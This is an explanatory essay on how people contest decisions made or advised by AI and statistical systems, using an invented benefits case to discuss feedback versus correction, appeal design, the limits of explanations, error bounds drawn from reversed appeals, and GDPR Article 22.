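# Feedback and Correction in AI Decision Systems: When an Objection Changes the Outcome

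## Feedback, correction and the parts of an appeal

Government agencies, banks, insurers and online platforms use software to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. These decisions include who gets a loan, whose benefit stops and which posts are removed. People who think a decision is wrong can often object through an appeal form, a complaints line, a dispute process or a feedback button. Some objections reverse the decision, some lead the organisation to change the software or stop using it, and others are recorded but never read again.

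An invented case helps separate the parts of the process. Wanda Kerr works part-time in a school kitchen, earns 1,100 a month and applies for a benefit that helps low earners with their rent. Her employer reports her pay to the tax office, which passes the figure to the benefits agency. In March a payroll clerk enters a supervisor's pay, 2,900, under Kerr's name. The agency uses a statistical model, bought from a contractor, to estimate from each applicant's record the probability that her income will stay under the legal limit for the coming year. Anyone who scores above 0.7 gets the benefit. Kerr scores 0.2 and receives a refusal the same evening. She opens her online account, presses "I disagree" and attaches a payslip.

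### What the objection would have to change

The outcome of Kerr's case, and of her next one, depends on several things at once. Together they make up the system state: the data record, the decision, the rule or threshold, the model, and the policy of using it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write an automated decision as a short formula that pulls some of these apart. Let x̃ stand for the data the organisation holds about a person (the tilde is a reminder that the true value, x, may differ), p̂ for the trained model and τ for the threshold. Then the software approves the application if

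p̂(x̃) > τ

and refuses it otherwise. For Kerr, x̃ contains the pay of 2,900, p̂(x̃) is 0.2 and τ is 0.7. Suppose the same model returns 0.9 once somebody enters her real pay. Then the model and the threshold can stay as they are, and only the record needs to change. But the refusal won't disappear when the record changes. Someone has to run the case again. The policy of use lies outside the formula altogether: it is the agency's choice to run the model in the first place, to trust the payroll feed over a payslip, and to send out refusals that no official has read.

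| Layer | In Kerr's case | What an objection would have to change | Who normally has the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Pay of 2,900 for March | The figure at its source, and the agency's copy | The employer; sometimes the agency |
| Decision | The refusal | The outcome, with any money owed | A caseworker, internal reviewer or tribunal |
| Rule or threshold | The income limit; the 0.7 cut-off | The limit or cut-off for every applicant | Lawmakers for the limit; agency managers for the cut-off |
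| Model | The calculation that turns records into probabilities | Its inputs, training data or fitted values | The contractor, usually at the agency's request |
| Policy of use | Automatic refusals; payroll data outranks payslips | When staff use the model, or whether they use it | The agency's leadership, a minister or a court |

Errors can enter at any of these layers. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations from an American workshop on government AI, lists inaccurate data about the individual, programmed rules that do not match the law, models trained on bad data, and officials who misread a recommendation. It adds that a probabilistic tool will get some cases wrong even when everyone has done everything right. A person adversely affected by such an error has a good objection, though there may be nothing to correct except that one decision.

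Real claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can face a problem like Kerr's. Employers report wages to the tax authority through the Real Time Information system. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then calculates earnings from the reported date and amount, according to its staff guidance, *138 Real Time Information V12.0*. Opperman (2023), answering a parliamentary question for the DWP, said that when an employer's report is wrong, the department amends the award and pays what it owes, "with no loss to the claimant".

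The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that supports welfare advisers, has a template letter for claimants whose award DWP has already corrected at least once, only for the same false earnings to come back and cut it again (*JR171 template letter UC repeated RTI incorrect error Apr 2026*, 2026). The regulations let DWP set the payroll feed aside when it appears incorrect, and the letter accuses the department of not using that power. CPAG also argues that an appeal tribunal could deal with the amount of an award but could not order steps to stop the error from recurring, so the letter threatens judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. A campaigning charity's template doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it suggests that advisers see it often enough to want a standard letter.

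The claimant in that letter has won a case correction, a change to one person's record or decision that leaves the rule or model as it was. She now asks DWP to correct her own earnings and, going beyond her own case, to make sure its decision makers know what to do when a feed is wrong. If DWP did that, and staff began to accept good evidence from other claimants too, the result would be a system correction, a change to the rule, model or policy so that similar cases also come out differently. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) divides the outcomes of disputes similarly. It separates reinstated benefits and compensation for individuals from repair or withdrawal of the AI system and from reform of policies and services, with a further category for public acknowledgements without substantive action.

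### Feedback and correction

Kerr's click and her payslip are feedback, which is an objection or signal that an organisation receives but is not bound to act on. A correction is a change in the system or its output that someone can trace to an objection. If the contractor happens to retrain the model in June and Kerr's next application goes through, she is better off, but this is not a correction because no one can trace the change to her objection.

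This is a working distinction, and engineers define "feedback" more strictly. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook chapter on control engineering, defines it as a connection between two or more systems in which each influences the other. The basic loop has a sensor, a computation and an actuator. In a heated room, a thermometer senses the temperature, a controller compares it with the temperature the occupant has set, and a switch turns the boiler on or off. The room then warms or cools, and the thermometer registers the change. If the loop is broken at any point, it is open, as with a boiler that runs on a timer and heats the room even when it is already too hot.

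A complaint log that can't lead to a changed decision is like a sensor without an actuator. The agency can count objections like Kerr's, sort them by topic and chart them, but her refusal will stand. A shorter complaint form does little for Kerr if nobody who reads it can change a payment, even though ANU's *Control perspectives*, a university teaching page, suggests that better sensing would improve most feedback systems.

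The engineering analogy also explains why an organisation shouldn't let the button change the payment automatically. Feedback can carry noise from the sensor into the rest of the system, as FBSwiki warns, and can make the system unstable. An agency that rewrote its records after every objection would soon be paying people who were mistaken or lying. So something has to compare the decision with the right answer before changing it. The thermostat analogy is weaker here, because the room's occupant has already set the right temperature, while the two sides in an appeal often disagree about the right answer.

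In control theory, a controller that responds only in proportion to the present error does not force that error to zero. Engineers add an integral term, which accumulates past errors, to remove the remaining error. An agency that corrects Kerr's payment every month but never counts the corrections has no equivalent of that term.

### Standing, review and remedy

For Kerr's objection to become a correction, she needs standing, a review and a remedy.

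Standing means being recognised as someone entitled to object, about a matter that may be objected to. British claimants can go wrong here even when the outcome is plainly about them, as Kerr's refusal is. Revenuebenefits' *Universal credit*, a guide for advisers, explains that when reported earnings alter an award automatically, the alteration is not a formal decision and carries no right of appeal. The claimant must first ask for a formal decision, which DWP has to make within 14 days or as soon as practicable, and can then challenge that. Turn2us' *How do I challenge a Universal Credit decision*, a charity guide, advises that a dispute about the earnings figure can start with a note in the claimant's online journal. A claimant may mistake this note for an appeal, when it is only feedback. It may go to a back-office disputes team outside the appeals process, and CPAG has received reports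 of that team's process taking up to three months.

Standing also depends on what a person wants to object to. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Many submitters wanted people to be able to challenge an algorithm's design, training data and decision rules as well as its output, and several wanted to allow group actions or representatives who could object on someone's behalf. One wanted to extend the right to people an algorithm might affect in the future. Kerr is plainly entitled to dispute her own pay, but it is much less clear whether she may dispute the 0.7 cut-off. A process that admits only complaints about individual records will rarely produce a system correction.

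Review is a second look by someone with the information, time and authority to decide differently. If Kerr has standing but her case goes to an official who sees only the agency's screen, with pay of 2,900 and a score of 0.2, that official will confirm the refusal in good faith. Some laws grant a right to human intervention, but *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a review of the research literature, points out that a person at the end of the process may be no safeguard without the authority or ability to use more information than the AI supplied. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model where the reasoning in a case depends on it. Reviewers also need time. An official who has the payslip and the power to reverse the refusal, but only three minutes for the file, may never open the attachment.

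Remedy is what the organisation does once an objection succeeds, such as reversing the decision, paying compensation or repairing the system. Suppose the reviewer finds for Kerr and marks the file "upheld", but no instruction reaches the payments team, so she still cannot pay her rent. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) identifies a successful challenge that produces no correction as one type of failure. A remedy can also be too small. If the agency restores the benefit only from May, Kerr is still short for March and April.

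### Contestation, explanation and recourse

The agency might answer Kerr's click with a counterfactual explanation, a common kind that describes a change in the data that would have changed the result, such as "Had your monthly pay been below 1,400, we would have approved your application." Kerr could use this explanation in two ways. If she accepts the refusal as correct and looks for a way to qualify next time, she is seeking recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result from a decision rule taken as correct. Her pay is already below 1,400, so she has nothing to change. If she replies that the agency has her pay wrong and must reverse the refusal, she is contesting it. Contestation means arguing that a decision or system is wrong and demanding that it be changed.

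Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which is aimed at a future decision, from contestation, which is aimed at a past one. In their example of a bad record, a bank refuses a mortgage because its system has the applicant's debt-to-income ratio wrong. An explanation that mentions the ratio will alert her. But many such explanations are true of any one refusal, and nothing guarantees that she receives the useful one. Kerr's application might also have succeeded if she had had two more children, but a letter telling her so would be accurate and useless. The organisation also chooses which explanation to give, and may prefer one that doesn't expose its mistake. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank would do better to show applicants the record and ask them to check it.

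Freiesleben and colleagues prove a harsher result mathematically. Even for someone with sound intuitions about how the model should behave, several standard explanation methods reveal at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case, not whether it erred in the case itself. They look instead for evidence that, by the organisation's own standards, ought to overturn a decision. A wrong record qualifies if the corrected data would reverse the outcome, because an agency that rejected the new result would be rejecting its own model. Proof of a relevant fact that the model has no field for also qualifies, such as proof that Kerr's contract ends in July.

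Their remaining ground concerns the model. Suppose an applicant's record is correct, and the contractor could equally well have delivered any of ten models, all from the same training process and about equally accurate. Six refuse her and four approve. Six are therefore wrong about her if the data warrant approval, and four are wrong if the data warrant refusal, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong in her case. That is a serious reason to doubt the refusal, and she could not discover it from her own file.

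The two papers differ over how much an objector has to show. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence of possible error to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want grounds for reversal. The lower standard makes more sense at the start for someone in Kerr's position, because the agency holds most of the evidence and she may need the review to see it. Huang and Grote also limit contestation to individual decisions and treat objections to using the model on a whole population as a separate matter, which they call justification. But real objectors mix the two, as the claimant in CPAG's letter does, so we need a wider definition of contestation to follow what happens to them.

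### How AI alters the parts

A clerk can mistype a record without AI, and people had trouble correcting records long before machine learning. AI adds new points at which an objection can stall. Standing, for example, becomes doubtful when there is no identifiable decision to object to. If the agency used its model only to choose which applications staff should open first, Kerr's might go unopened for months without anyone refusing it.

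Review suffers when the reviewer sees only a score. Landau and colleagues describe a loan officer who lends only to people with credit scores above 580 and so rejects an applicant who scores exactly 580. The officer nominally made the decision, but the score determined it. Remedy can also be difficult when an agency buys its model, because only the vendor may be able to alter or even inspect it. Landau and colleagues therefore want contracts to require that people can challenge the system's decisions, and to bar vendors from using trade secrecy to frustrate those challenges. They also want agencies to have an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system altogether.

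Automation can also make an objection easier to prove. A caseworker cannot reliably reconstruct her reasoning from March, but software can repeat a decision exactly if the agency has logged the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules at the time, as Alfrink and colleagues recommend. A reviewer could then rerun Kerr's application with one number changed and see the refusal turn into an approval. The agency could also use the logs to look for other applicants whose pay the same employer had misreported. If the contractor replaced the model in May and kept no copy of the old one, neither check would be reliable, and Kerr would have to argue from her payslip again.

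## Theories of why objections fail and what appeals reveal

### Five points of failure

An objection like Kerr's can fail before anyone considers whether she is right. In *Beyond Explanation*, independent researcher Matthew Stewart sorts such failures into five types and arranges them as a pipeline, where a failure at any stage stops the objection.

The first failure is opacity, where the person doesn't know why the decision went against her. If Kerr's refusal reads only "You do not qualify", she can't tell whether to dispute her pay, her rent or her address. Laws that require organisations to give reasons deal with this failure. Stewart thinks researchers and regulators have concentrated on it and given the other failures too little attention.

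An agency can also give an explanation without evidence. Suppose the letter adds, "We expect your earnings to exceed the limit." Kerr now has a reason but can't check it, because the agency hasn't shown her the 2,900 figure. Stewart wants objectors to be able to verify the data about them, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test whether a different input would change the result.

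If Kerr had evidence but no forum, she would have a payslip that disproves the 2,900 figure and an "I disagree" button that leads only to a satisfaction survey. Stewart would make a route of appeal mandatory. If there were a forum but no standards, an official would read her payslip, but officials would have no published rule on whether a payslip outranks the payroll feed. One might accept hers while another rejected the same kind of document from a colleague in the same kitchen. Published standards and a record of past rulings would help here. If there were standards but no remedies, her file could be marked "upheld" but never reach the payments team, as described earlier. Stewart would require the organisation to correct the error.

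The order is less strict in practice. Kerr got her payslip from her employer, so a competent reviewer could find in her favour even if the agency had explained nothing. Stewart acknowledges a larger gap in the list, which covers only one person's challenge. An agency could fix all five failures for everyone who objects and still leave the same mistake in other people's files.

### What it takes to open a case and to win it

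Kerr needs less evidence to start a review than to reverse the decision. Evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to start a review, and Huang and Grote call this the triggering standard. Their overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision.

Kerr's payslip easily meets the triggering standard. The agency's record shows her earning 2,900 in March, but the payslip, from the same employer, shows 1,100, and someone should check which is right. The payslip alone doesn't justify a reversal, because it could be forged, or the school could have paid her a second sum that month. Even if 1,100 is correct, the model might still produce a refusal for some other reason. A reviewer can settle these doubts by calling the school and running the application again. If the school confirms the figure and the new score is 0.9, the agency has grounds to reverse.

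An agency can go wrong by confusing the standard for reopening a case with the standard for reversing a decision. If it demands proof that the decision was wrong before it will open the file, Kerr would have to rerun the decision, which only the agency can do. But an agency that reverses every decision that looks doubtful will end up paying some people who submitted forged payslips.

Stewart proposes a numerical triggering standard. A rejected applicant would submit altered versions of her application, changing only things that shouldn't matter. She would have grounds for appeal if a change flipped the outcome or moved her rank by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the cutoff. Three or more changes that together fit a known pattern of discrimination would also count. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old called Maria scores 0.42 in a hiring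 test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to explain the difference, though the result doesn't prove that it should hire her. Stewart offers the thresholds to show that such a rule is workable, and expects regulators to adjust them.

Kerr's case must be handled differently because pay is supposed to affect the decision. When she changes 2,900 to 1,100 and the refusal becomes an approval, the model is working as it should. The new result helps her only because she can also show that 1,100 is the true figure.

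### What an explanation can prove

Many organisations would rather send people an explanation than let them query the model. As noted earlier, Freiesleben and colleagues found that standard explanations reveal errors only somewhere near a person's case, which limits what anyone can do with the explanation they receive.

Their argument distinguishes three decisions about the same person. The ideal decision, d\*, depends on whether the applicant's income will in fact stay under the limit, which the agency wants to know but nobody can observe in advance. The warranted decision, d(x), approves her if the true probability that it will, given her true data, is above the threshold. The actual decision, d̂(x̃), uses the agency's model and the agency's record of her data. An applicant can establish that the agency erred by showing that the actual decision differs from the warranted one or, better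 still, from the ideal one.

Tomas Reid, another invented applicant, has an accurate record. The agency refuses him and sends a counterfactual explanation: it would have approved him if his tenancy had begun a week earlier. Reid replies that a week can't matter, and that two people so alike deserve the same decision. If he is right, the correct decision d is the same for Reid (x) and the imaginary applicant with the earlier tenancy (x′), but the model's decision d̂ is not. That is, d(x) = d(x′) but d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x′), so the model is wrong about one of them. The explanation doesn't show whether the agency should have approved Reid or should refuse both.

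LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) proves even less. It generates made-up applicants similar to the real one, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Suppose Reid's weights wrongly show that higher pay raises the predicted chance of staying under an income limit. If the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, this shows only that the model gives a wrong probability for some applicant similar to Reid. That probability might be 0.35 when it should be 0.30, but both are far below 0.7, so correcting it wouldn't change the decision. Anchors, a method that searches for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer, can at best show that the model makes a wrong decision about some applicant similar to Reid. Most models make some mistakes, so none of this gives the agency much reason to reverse Reid's refusal.

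The proof covers mistakes about facts and probabilities, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. An important exception is therefore possible, as in the explanation Huang and Grote consider, "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview." The dependence on race is itself wrong, so the applicant can object without working out whose job performance the model misjudged. But that explanation is hard to obtain. A model's decision might not change when only race or only sex is changed, yet still favour applicants who are both white and male. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of suspect features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

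All three papers recommend letting people put their own questions to the model. Stewart would allow 50 queries. Huang and Grote also want a limit, because repeated queries can expose private data or let an outsider reconstruct the model, and they would provide case workers to help people choose what to ask. Kerr needs one query, but without this help, a rejected applicant who doesn't realise that a mental illness affected a personality test could use the whole allowance on the wrong questions.

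### Four designs for a right to contest

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) describes four archetypes of contestation, formed from two choices that legislators make. The first is between a contestation rule, which fixes details such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, and a contestation standard, which establishes that people may contest but leaves the details to later decision-makers. The second is whether the law covers only procedure or also sets substantive grounds on which a challenge should succeed. Under the paper's definition of a standard, quoted in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), the later decision-makers may be "private or public", so an organisation may end up designing the process for complaints against itself.

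Here is how each archetype might read in a benefits law:

| | Procedure only | Procedure and substantive grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Kerr has 30 days to object, and the agency has 14 days to reply | The same deadlines, and the agency must reverse a refusal that depends on a wrong pay figure |
| **Standard** | "Applicants may contest a refusal" | "Applicants may contest a refusal that rests on inaccurate data" |

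Kerr is best off in the top right-hand corner, because her case is a common one that lawmakers could foresee. Reid's case is unusual, so a closed list of grounds might leave him with no basis for an objection. A broad standard could cover his case, but he wouldn't know what he had to prove. The procedural rule is the easiest to satisfy without helping anybody, because the agency can send every objector the same rejection on day 14.

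In *Working Law* (2016), a book on American civil rights law, the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how such arrangements can become mere show. Under Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, organisations respond to a vague law by creating visible structures, such as policies and grievance offices. Judges come to accept these structures as signs of compliance, so the organisations end up shaping the law meant to restrain them. In Kerr's case, the agency would install its button, publish its response times and cite both in court. A judge satisfied with that would never ask how often the button had changed a decision.

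*Beyond Explanation* addresses this worry and a similar one about audits in Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997). Stewart replies that querying a model produces evidence a regulator can check independently, which makes it harder to fake than a printed explanation. An organisation could still cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one, much as carmakers cheated in emissions tests, so Stewart would add unannounced inspections. This is a good reply to the worry about evidence, but an agency could still run an honest test, agree that Kerr is right and do nothing. To catch that, someone has to count reversals and check that the payments followed.

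### Huq's objections to individual appeals

The case for letting individuals appeal is partly about fairness to them and partly about information. Kerr, for example, knows what she earns better than the agency does. Landau and colleagues add that individual challenges can reveal systemic errors. Kaminski and Urban want an individual right to appeal in addition to regulation of whole systems, and see that right as a continuation of American due process.

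Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is the most thorough critic of this view. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examines four possible foundations for such a right: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right. *The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of the phrase: contesting a machine's decision before a human reviewer, opting out of machine decisions, and barring machines from some decisions. Huq argues against a right close to the first, interpreting it as a demand for human judgement after a machine has classified someone.

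In the 2021 Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, one of Huq's objections to appeals is that people use them unequally. When the pandemic cancelled school-leaving exams in 2020, the International Baccalaureate and the British authorities estimated grades partly from data. Huq asks us to suppose that the estimates favoured wealthy schools. Wealthier families would also be better at appealing, so they would correct more of the grades that were too low. Their grades that were too high would stand, because they would have no reason to appeal them. Some might also persuade a reviewer to raise a grade that was correctly low. Huq did not measure who appealed, but the reasoning applies to any process that relies on people to come forward.

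The other objection concerns the reviewers. Huq argues that research since a 1954 work by the psychologist Paul Meehl has tended to find that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool produces more mistakes. That is a serious problem when an official reads Kerr's file, dislikes the score of 0.2 and overrides it on a hunch. But an official who replaces 2,900 with 1,100 is correcting the model's input rather than competing with the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of additional evidence will, on average, make no more errors than one who ignores it. Real officials don't do this, so Huq's doubt still applies, but more narrowly. And when the 2020 article compares the accuracy of people and machines, it expressly sets aside the objection that a machine can't take in new evidence from the person, which is what Kerr wants it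 to do.

Huq's own example may count against the argument. MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, flagged 40,195 claims between 2013 and 2015, and about 85 per cent of the accusations were false. When officials worked with the system, about 44 per cent were false. Huq remarks that this is hardly better than a coin toss, but it is also roughly half the 85 per cent rate. The officials may have handled different kinds of claims, however, in which case the comparison wouldn't measure how much their review helped.

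Huq would replace the individual appeal with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He uses "well-calibrated" to describe a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. This is looser than the statistical meaning, where predictions of 70 per cent come true about 70 per cent of the time. In the 2020 article, courts would enforce this right, whereas in the Psyche essay Huq prefers mandatory audits or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right to a human decision has failed on all counts, but looks for other legal mechanisms to strengthen people's agency.

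Another alternative still relies on objectors but lets them act together. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to collectively challenge AI decisions that don't serve its interests. A tenants' association could then challenge the 0.7 cut-off, or the policy of trusting payroll data over payslips, without first finding a claimant whose case depended on it. An article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog observes that courts mostly deal with the effects of decisions on specific individuals, so ordinary litigation is a poor substitute. Huq doubts that granting individual rights will get scattered, vulnerable people to organise.

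These arguments are good reasons to have audits and collective challenges, but weaker reasons to do without individual appeals, because an audit that finds a 10 per cent error rate doesn't give Kerr the money for rent. Stewart treats the mechanisms as complements, with evidence from one person's case prompting an investigation of the system. Huq's point about unequal use is a problem for this approach also, because if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, it isn't clear that we can learn anything about other people's cases from theirs.

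### What reversals prove about a whole system

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) show how successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. The three work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical.

Suppose a platform's software removes D posts within a defined group, say one policy area in one language over one month. Of these, F were wrong by the platform's own policy. Nobody knows F. The platform does know R, the number of removals that it reversed on appeal. If it made each reversal on the original evidence and by the original standard, then every reversed removal is also a wrong removal. The reversed removals are a subset of the wrong ones, and a subset can't be larger than the set that contains it. So

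R ≤ F.

In the paper's example, a platform sets an error budget of 3 per cent, promising in advance that no more than that share of its removals will be wrong. For 1,000,000 removals, the budget allows 30,000 mistakes. The platform has already conceded 47,000 mistakes, or 4.7 per cent, by reversing those removals. It has therefore missed its target by at least 17,000, which can be calculated without sampling or rechecking any posts.

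Some of those reversals may not have been real admissions of error. A moderator might have restored a post out of goodwill, or by mistake. Let ε be the share of such reversals. Then F is at least (1 − ε)R, and the platform has still missed its target as long as (1 − ε)R is more than 30,000. The conclusion fails only when ε reaches

1 − 30,000/47,000 ≈ 0.362.

The platform could reject the finding only by claiming that at least 36.2 per cent of its own reversals were not genuine corrections. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge how plausible that claim is.

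The argument depends on these assumptions, which the paper numbers from A0 to A5:

| Assumption | What it requires | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A0, containment | Every counted reversal concerns one of the D removals | The platform sets the reversals it made in March against the removals it made in March, though many of the posts came down in February |
| A1, no double counting | Different reversals concern different removals | Two successful appeals over one post count twice |
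| A2, same decision problem | The reviewer uses the same evidence, context, policy version and strictness | The user supplies new facts, or the appeals team restores posts whenever it is in doubt |
| A3, competent review | A reversal correctly identifies a removal that was wrong under the policy | A reviewer restores a post that the policy forbids |
| A4, sound audit | Any audit interval covers the true figure as often as it should, and appeal status doesn't affect the sample | Auditors leave out posts that users have appealed |
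| A5, real target | The budget covers this group of removals, and the platform set it before knowing the outcomes | The 3 per cent was a long-run ambition |

The inequality requires only A0 to A3, and ε allows for some failure of A2 and A3. We use A5 when we compare the result with the target. A4 matters only if someone adds an audit.

The bound holds even if the people who appeal differ from those who don't, because no assumption in the table requires the two groups to be alike. Suppose 60,000 removals were wrong. If every affected user appealed and won, R would be 60,000. If only the confident and well educated appealed, R might be 20,000, and if the form was hard to find, it might be 500. Selective appealing can lower R as far as zero, which makes the bound looser, but it can't raise R above 60,000. Appeals against correct removals affect the bound only if reviewers wrongly grant them,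 and ε accounts for that.

An estimate of the overall error rate is much less reliable than the bound. If reviewers reverse 80 per cent of appealed decisions, we can't conclude that 80 per cent of all decisions were wrong, because people with good cases may be more likely to appeal. The bound doesn't extrapolate from appealed decisions to the rest. It also works on incomplete counts, because once genuine reversals pass 30,000, the platform has missed its target regardless of how the remaining appeals turn out. In the example, that happens when about 64 per cent of the eventual 47,000 reversals have been counted.

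However, a low count of reversals does not show that F is low. With 500 reversals, F could be 500 or 500,000. If the platform allows appeals against only 2 per cent of its removals, R can never exceed a 3 per cent budget, however bad the moderation is. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want such a result reported as "uninformative" and warn against treating any result within the budget as evidence that the moderation is sound.

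The platform could not reliably detect poor moderation by auditing a random sample, calculating an upper limit for F, and raising an alarm whenever R exceeds it. If the audit is sound, F will exceed that limit only rarely, perhaps 2.5 per cent of the time. R is never larger than F, so it will exceed the limit no more often than that, however bad the moderation is. As quality falls, a sound audit finds more errors and the limit rises with them. An alarm therefore points to a bad audit or mismatched records. To learn about quality from R, the platform needs to compare it with a target fixed beforehand.

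It also needs an honest appeals process. A platform that grants fewer appeals lowers R without correcting any wrong removals. If it defines its accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, it will also appear more accurate. This is a concrete case of Edelman's worry, since the complaints process would produce the figures that the platform cites in its own defence. Reviewers can also lower R unintentionally if they share the software's misreading of a policy and so uphold its mistakes.

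A2 is the troublesome assumption for a benefits agency. Kerr wins because of a payslip that the model never saw, so her reversal doesn't belong in R. It shows that the record was wrong, but not whether the model was. On a platform, the disputed post is often most of the evidence, while benefit appeals can depend on new documents. To use the bound, an agency would have to log separately the cases in which a reviewer reread the same file and disagreed. It could still apply the same subset reasoning to errors in its records. If reviewers confirm 5,000 wrong pay figures, the records contained at least that many.

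### The errors that nobody appeals

An appeals process can leave most wrong decisions in place even when most appeals succeed. In a hypothetical example, an agency issues 100,000 refusals in a year, and 10,000 of them are wrong. Of the people wrongly refused, 1,000 (10 per cent) appeal. Reviewers reverse 800 (80 per cent) of those refusals, and the agency pays the people affected. The other 9,200 wrong refusals stand.

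The agency can truthfully report that four out of five wrongly refused people who appealed got their money. It could also compare its 800 reversals, which are 0.8 per cent of refusals, with a 3 per cent error budget and conclude that it is within budget, even though the true error rate is 10 per cent.

In general, if F is the number of wrong decisions, a the share of them that people appeal, and r the share of those appealed that reviewers reverse, then F(1 − ar) wrong decisions remain. With these figures, better reviewing makes little difference. Perfect reviewers would still leave 9,000 errors, because they would see only 1,000. Doubling the share appealed, with the same reviewers, would leave 8,400.

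Suppose the next year brings another 100,000 refusals and people appeal as before. If the agency has made only case corrections, it makes 10,000 new mistakes and reverses 800 of them. Suppose instead staff study the first year's reversals and find one fault behind 6,000 of the 10,000 errors, such as a payroll feed that mixes up employees at the same workplace. They repair it, and in the second year the agency makes 4,000 wrong refusals and reverses 320 of them on appeal. The agency could also search its old files for the fault and reopen the affected cases. If the people affected appealed at the same rate as everyone else, 480 of the 6,000 have already won, and the agency would find the other 5,520.

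| What the agency does after year 1 | Wrong refusals in year 2 | Reversed on appeal in year 2 | Left standing from year 2 | Left standing from both years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Case corrections only | 10,000 | 800 | 9,200 | 18,400 |
| Repairs the fault | 4,000 | 320 | 3,680 | 12,880 |
| Repairs the fault and reopens old cases | 4,000 | 320 | 3,680 | 7,360 |

To get the second year's remaining errors down to 3,680 through appeals alone, 79 per cent of wrongly refused people would have to appeal.

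Totals can hide the unequal use of appeals that concerns Huq. If the 10,000 wrongly refused people fall into two equal groups, and 18 per cent of one group appeal but only 2 per cent of the other, the agency still reverses 800 refusals, but 720 belong to the first group and 80 to the second. If a different fault affects each group, staff who read the reversed files will see nine examples of the first group's fault for every one of the second's, and may well repair only the first. A random sample of 800 refusals would contain fewer errors, about 80, but around 40 would come from each group, so the agency would see that both faults were equally common.

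## What the law requires of review and remedy

The law where Kerr lives determines whether her agency has to answer her objection and what it owes her if she is right. This section compares laws on four questions: who may object, who reviews the objection and with what powers, whether a successful objection must change the outcome, and whether it can lead to a change in the rule or model. Most of the laws below allow a wide range of people to object but are less clear about what follows when the objector is right. Few let one person's objection lead to a change in the model.

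### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that refusing a social benefit counts as a legal effect. If Kerr lived in an EU country, Article 22 would therefore cover the refusal she received, which no official read, and the agency would need a law that authorises automatic refusals.

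An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. When a statute authorises the decision, as in Kerr's case, the statute must provide suitable safeguards. A recital, which is explanatory and not binding on its own, indicates that these safeguards should include the same rights.

Europe's data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains. An organisation might prefer to treat it as a right that people have to invoke, but such a right helps only those who know about it, which is relevant to Huq's worry that people use appeals unequally. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes survey research in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they could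 ask for human intervention.

Under the authorities' joint guidelines of 2017, the agency can't escape Article 22 just by having an official click "confirm" on every refusal. Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, meaning the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In a 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), added that reviewers must actually overrule the software when a case warrants it.

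It is harder to tell from outside whether a review is meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a training firm's article and not a legal standard, Hennis (2026) suggests checking that reviewers can see why the software flagged a particular person, have time to disagree, and depart from its proposals often enough to show that they can. The first two checks are sensible, but the third relies on the override rate, which is easy to misread. If 2 per cent of the model's refusals are wrong, a perfect reviewer will reverse 2 per cent of them, but so will a reviewer who reverses every fiftieth refusal without reading the file. An inspector would learn more by checking whether the reviewer had opened the evidence, such as Kerr's payslip.

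Sometimes a person makes the final decision but relies almost entirely on a score from another company. In a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau Schufa, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 would then cover the score even though the loan officer described earlier, who rejects everyone with a score of 580 or less, makes the final decision. The applicant could object to the bureau, which controls the model, as well as to the lender, which sees only the result.

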